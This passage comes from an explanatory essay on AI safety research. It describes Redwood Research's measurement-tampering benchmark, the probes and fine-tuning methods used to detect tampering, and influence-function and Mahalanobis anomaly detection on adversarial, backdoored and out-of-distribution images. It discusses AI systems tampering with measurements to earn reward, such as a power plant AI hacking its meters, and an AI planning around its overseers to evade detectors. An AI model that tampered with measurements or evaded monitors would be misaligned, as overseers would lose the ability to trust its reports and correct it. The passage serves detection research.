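Christiano expected ELK to be easy in these worlds. An honest reporter should be no harder to learn there than one that imitates a human observer, so simply training a classifier to tell the cases apart should work. Solving them with MAD seemed harder to him, but he thought a solution that did so would be fairly likely to carry over to more challenging cases.

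### Four sets of tampered measurements

Few experiments have come as close to the vault problem as these toy worlds would. The most direct attempt is a Redwood Research benchmark, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). In each of its four data sets, several measurements can all indicate success when the real outcome is a failure.

In the first data set, the vault is a Python list that initially contains an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber each run code that can add, remove or replace objects, or alter the vault's functions. The three measurements taken afterwards are the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness of any object, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report the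 shine and print the description. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements still look right. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, in which the measurements look right and the diamond is there.

The other data sets have the same structure. The last column shows how well a language model learned to predict whether all the measurements in an untrusted case would be positive.

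| Data set | What the detector must decide | Measurements | Trusted cases | AUROC of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Whether the diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | Code built only from simple actions | 0.93 |
| Stories | Whether an AI in a story will really make its profit target | An auditor's check of the bank's website, a call to the bank, a review of transactions | Stories in very simple English | 0.91 |
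| Text properties | Whether a text meets the last condition on a list | Positive emotions, predictions and a film reference in a rewritten version | Texts rewritten without misleading changes | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Between 5 and 10 test cases | Functions of four lines or fewer | 0.80 |

The function set most resembles a problem that programmers already have. For example, a function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The text set is the most contrived. If a text meets the last condition on a list, a language model rewrites it to add joy, predictions and a film reference, but other conditions on the list can trigger similar changes.

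Roger and colleagues score a detector by its AUROC at separating real positives from fake ones. A detector that used only the measurements would get 0.5, because the measurements are positive in both cases.

### Why this is a special case of ELK

The trusted set contains no tampering, so a classifier trained on it could learn to recognise either the diamond itself, like the direct translator in the ELK report, or measurements that look good, like the human simulator. These two classifiers give different answers only on fake positives, which occur only in the untrusted set, where the detector has no true labels.

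The model must also learn to predict tampered measurements. To predict what a program will print, it probably has to track what is in the vault, so a detector may be able to extract that information. When Roger and colleagues trained probes on the true labels, the probe for the story set was almost perfect, so the model did contain the information, and the difficulty was finding it without those labels.

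Simply asking a language model would solve some of these data sets, and GPT-4 supplied the true labels for the stories. But Roger and colleagues expect this to fail when a model can work out more than people can, because the model would probably answer with what people would believe.

They think tampering should be easier to detect than most hidden knowledge because there are several measurements. If the tampering is done poorly, the measurements may disagree. If it succeeds, they agree for a different reason than in the trusted cases, and ARC's two-sensor test was meant to exploit that difference.

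### Learning from tampering that failed

The simplest baseline trains a model on the trusted set and relies on it to learn the outcome rather than the measurements. Another trains a model to predict the measurements on all the data, and relies on it being less confident when someone has tampered with them. Most of the other methods start from this second model and train a probe on its activations.

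One probe looks for evidence of tampering. If the shine looks right but the printed description doesn't, someone has probably tampered with one of them. In the diamond set, the probe learns to distinguish 3,000 untrusted cases with conflicting measurements from 5,000 trusted cases. Roger and colleagues then apply it to cases where all the measurements look right, hoping that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model. ARC's idea of deleting half the steps of a plan relies on a similar assumption, but here the data already contains the failed attempts.

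The "dirtiness" probe is closer to MAD. It learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones without labels showing which untrusted ones are fake. The diamond set has 2,500 trusted positives, 8,000 untrusted real positives and 2,000 fake ones. If the untrusted real positives look just like the trusted ones but the fakes look different, the probe should give each fake a probability near 1 of being untrusted and every other positive a probability of about 0.76, which ranks the fakes above the rest.

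A third method removes the direction in the activations that separates untrusted cases with all measurements positive from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted set. Without that direction, the probe may have to rely on whether the diamond is there.

Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. The model learns to predict each individual measurement from every case, but it learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive only after the suspect cases are removed. A case is suspect if it is untrusted and all its measurements are positive. This is meant to make the model base the combined prediction on the diamond being safe, which explains why the measurements agree in trusted cases, rather than on separate acts of tampering.

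On the diamond set, the probe for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the methods compare with a probe trained on the true labels, writing both that none comes close and that four do.

Exclusion fine-tuning is meant to make the model rely on a shared cause, but that probably isn't why it worked. The AUROC was 0.90 even when the researchers left the suspect cases out entirely, so that the model didn't learn to predict their individual measurements either.

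The methods did less well elsewhere. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering was again the best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Some methods based on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. On the text set, the probe for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but did much worse than a probe with the true labels. On function correctness, the baselines beat the more elaborate methods.

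This may be partly because failed tampering leaves no clear evidence in the last two data sets. If a program passes some tests and fails others, it may just contain an ordinary mistake. The models also predicted the measurements poorly there, so they may not have represented the outcome well enough for any detector to find it.

### What the diamond scores depend on

In half of the cases that Roger and colleagues generated for the diamond set, the diamond is safe and all the measurements are positive, but at least one measurement would have been positive even if the diamond were missing. For example, the protector might have both saved the diamond and rewritten the function that reports shine. The researchers kept these cases for training but left them out when they scored the methods, because a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering would both be useful but should treat these cases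 differently. That's reasonable if the aim is to stop rewarding tampering, but without these cases the published scores can't show whether a method responds to the missing diamond or to the presence of tampering code.

The probes may also rely on patterns in the code that don't require much understanding of it. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the scores stayed much the same. They concluded that the models mostly used patterns unrelated to what they already knew about Python. The code came from 105 handwritten templates, which might make such patterns easier to find. Still, the methods worked about as well on actions from templates left out of the training data.

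The story set guards better against superficial clues. In many of the untrusted stories, the AI makes money by means that sound like tampering, such as hacking or forgery, but the report to the auditor is honest. In others, hackers try to convince the auditor that the AI has missed its target. A detector that flagged every mention of forgery would therefore make many mistakes.

The most successful method looks for evidence of tampering, but its probe stopped working in one variant of the stories, where the researchers added a passage that said whether the auditor would find such evidence. The probe may have learned to detect that the auditor would notice something rather than that someone had tampered. An AI that plans carefully around its overseers might also represent this distinction clearly, so the method could fail where it matters most. Some versions that trained a fresh model instead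 of a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95.

The benchmark also doesn't include an AI that tries to avoid detection. The researchers wrote or generated all the tampering themselves, and the models only predicted its results. Roger and colleagues proposed training an AI that has an incentive to tamper, then checking whether a detector can make it do the task properly. They expected their simple methods to fail seriously in some important cases.

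Even an imperfect detector could be useful for training. For example, an AI that runs a power plant and learns from electricity readings could get good readings by hacking the meters, and developers could use a detector to avoid rewarding this. They could tolerate some misses if the detector eventually drove tampering towards zero. They could also choose the detector's threshold without labels. For the diamond set, Roger and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores and chose a threshold that should have missed 5% of the fakes. It missed 3.8% with the probe for evidence of tampering and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. This method needs enough fakes to form a visible group in the scores, so it wouldn't help with the first attempt at a catastrophe.

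### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker chooses the alteration, but the weakness it exploits arises in ordinary training, so a test that uses these images doesn't depend on how a researcher plants an anomaly in the model.

In an exploratory experiment, EleutherAI tried the Mahalanobis distance on activations. On a standard classifier, it detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. On a robust classifier, trained to resist such images, it did no better than chance. Attribution features did slightly better than chance on the robust classifier, and their performance depended less on the layer.

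The failure on the robust classifier is hard to interpret. If the altered picture of a cat still gets the label "cat" for the usual reasons, a mechanism detector shouldn't flag it. If the attack succeeds, it may have had to add features that the classifier normally associates with the wrong label, so the classifier might still be reaching its answer in a fairly normal way. The attack's success rate would help to distinguish these explanations from a failure to detect a new mechanism.

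Keenan and colleagues got higher scores with influence functions, which compare how the model's losses on different cases vary when its weights change slightly. They used a standard CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor, and the offline version of their method. The AUROC depended on how the attacker had altered the images:

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | 0.972 |
| Square | 0.888 |
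| FGSM | 0.880 |

The stronger attacks here are PGD, which improves the alteration over many small steps, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They were easier to detect, which is encouraging because an attacker would prefer them. But this experiment included no other detectors, and its scores aren't comparable with EleutherAI's because the setups differ. Neither experiment tested an attacker who also tries to evade the detector.

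In another experiment, Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored classifier normal images, triggered images, adversarial images and photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in its training data. They plotted the images by how well their losses correlated. The images grouped mainly by label, and normal images were separate from both adversarial and triggered images with the same label. The house numbers were far from everything else. Keenan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It suggests that one method can respond to several kinds of anomaly, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise.

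### Foreign images and normal processing

The house numbers are OOD inputs. Keenan and colleagues used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, to compare influence functions with detectors designed to find such inputs. They treated images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as normal and tested the detectors on images from other datasets, some similar to the normal ones and some very different. The table gives AUROC.

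| Detector | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, very different | CIFAR-100, similar | CIFAR-100, very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Influence functions, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Probability of the top answer | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

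On similar images, the online version did worse than using the probability of the classifier's top answer, the method that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in 2016. The offline version did best on very different images. So influence functions are a reasonable way to find foreign images, but they have no clear advantage over methods that need much less computation.

OpenOOD penalises a detector for passing a foreign image even if the classifier processes it normally, so a lower score isn't necessarily worse for MAD. This could explain why influence functions did worse on similar images than on very different ones. But the other detectors in the table mostly show the same pattern, including ones that measure only how unusual an image is, so similar images may just be harder to recognise as foreign.

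On CIFAR-10, the online version still ranked a similar foreign image as more anomalous than a normal one in more than 80% of pairs. This ranking is correct if the classifier processes most of those foreign images in a new way. But if it processes many of them in its usual way, the detector will raise many false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs. We can't tell which is true from OpenOOD, because its labels record where an image came from, not how the classifier processed it.

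Keenan and colleagues also changed their method for this test. They measured how far the classifier's probabilities for all the labels moved when the weights changed, rather than measuring the loss on its original answer. They expected the classifier to be less certain about foreign images, and this version captures more of that uncertainty. It may therefore detect foreign images better than the version they used for backdoors, so the OpenOOD results are only indirect evidence of how often the backdoor detector would flag unfamiliar inputs.

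Redwood's benchmark separates unusual inputs from unusual mechanisms more clearly. Its real and fake positives both come from the untrusted set, and both can differ from anything in the trusted set. Flagging an unfamiliar program doesn't raise a detector's score if the diamond is still in the vault. Testing influence functions on the diamond and story sets would therefore show more directly whether they recognise tampering or mainly respond to unfamiliar cases.
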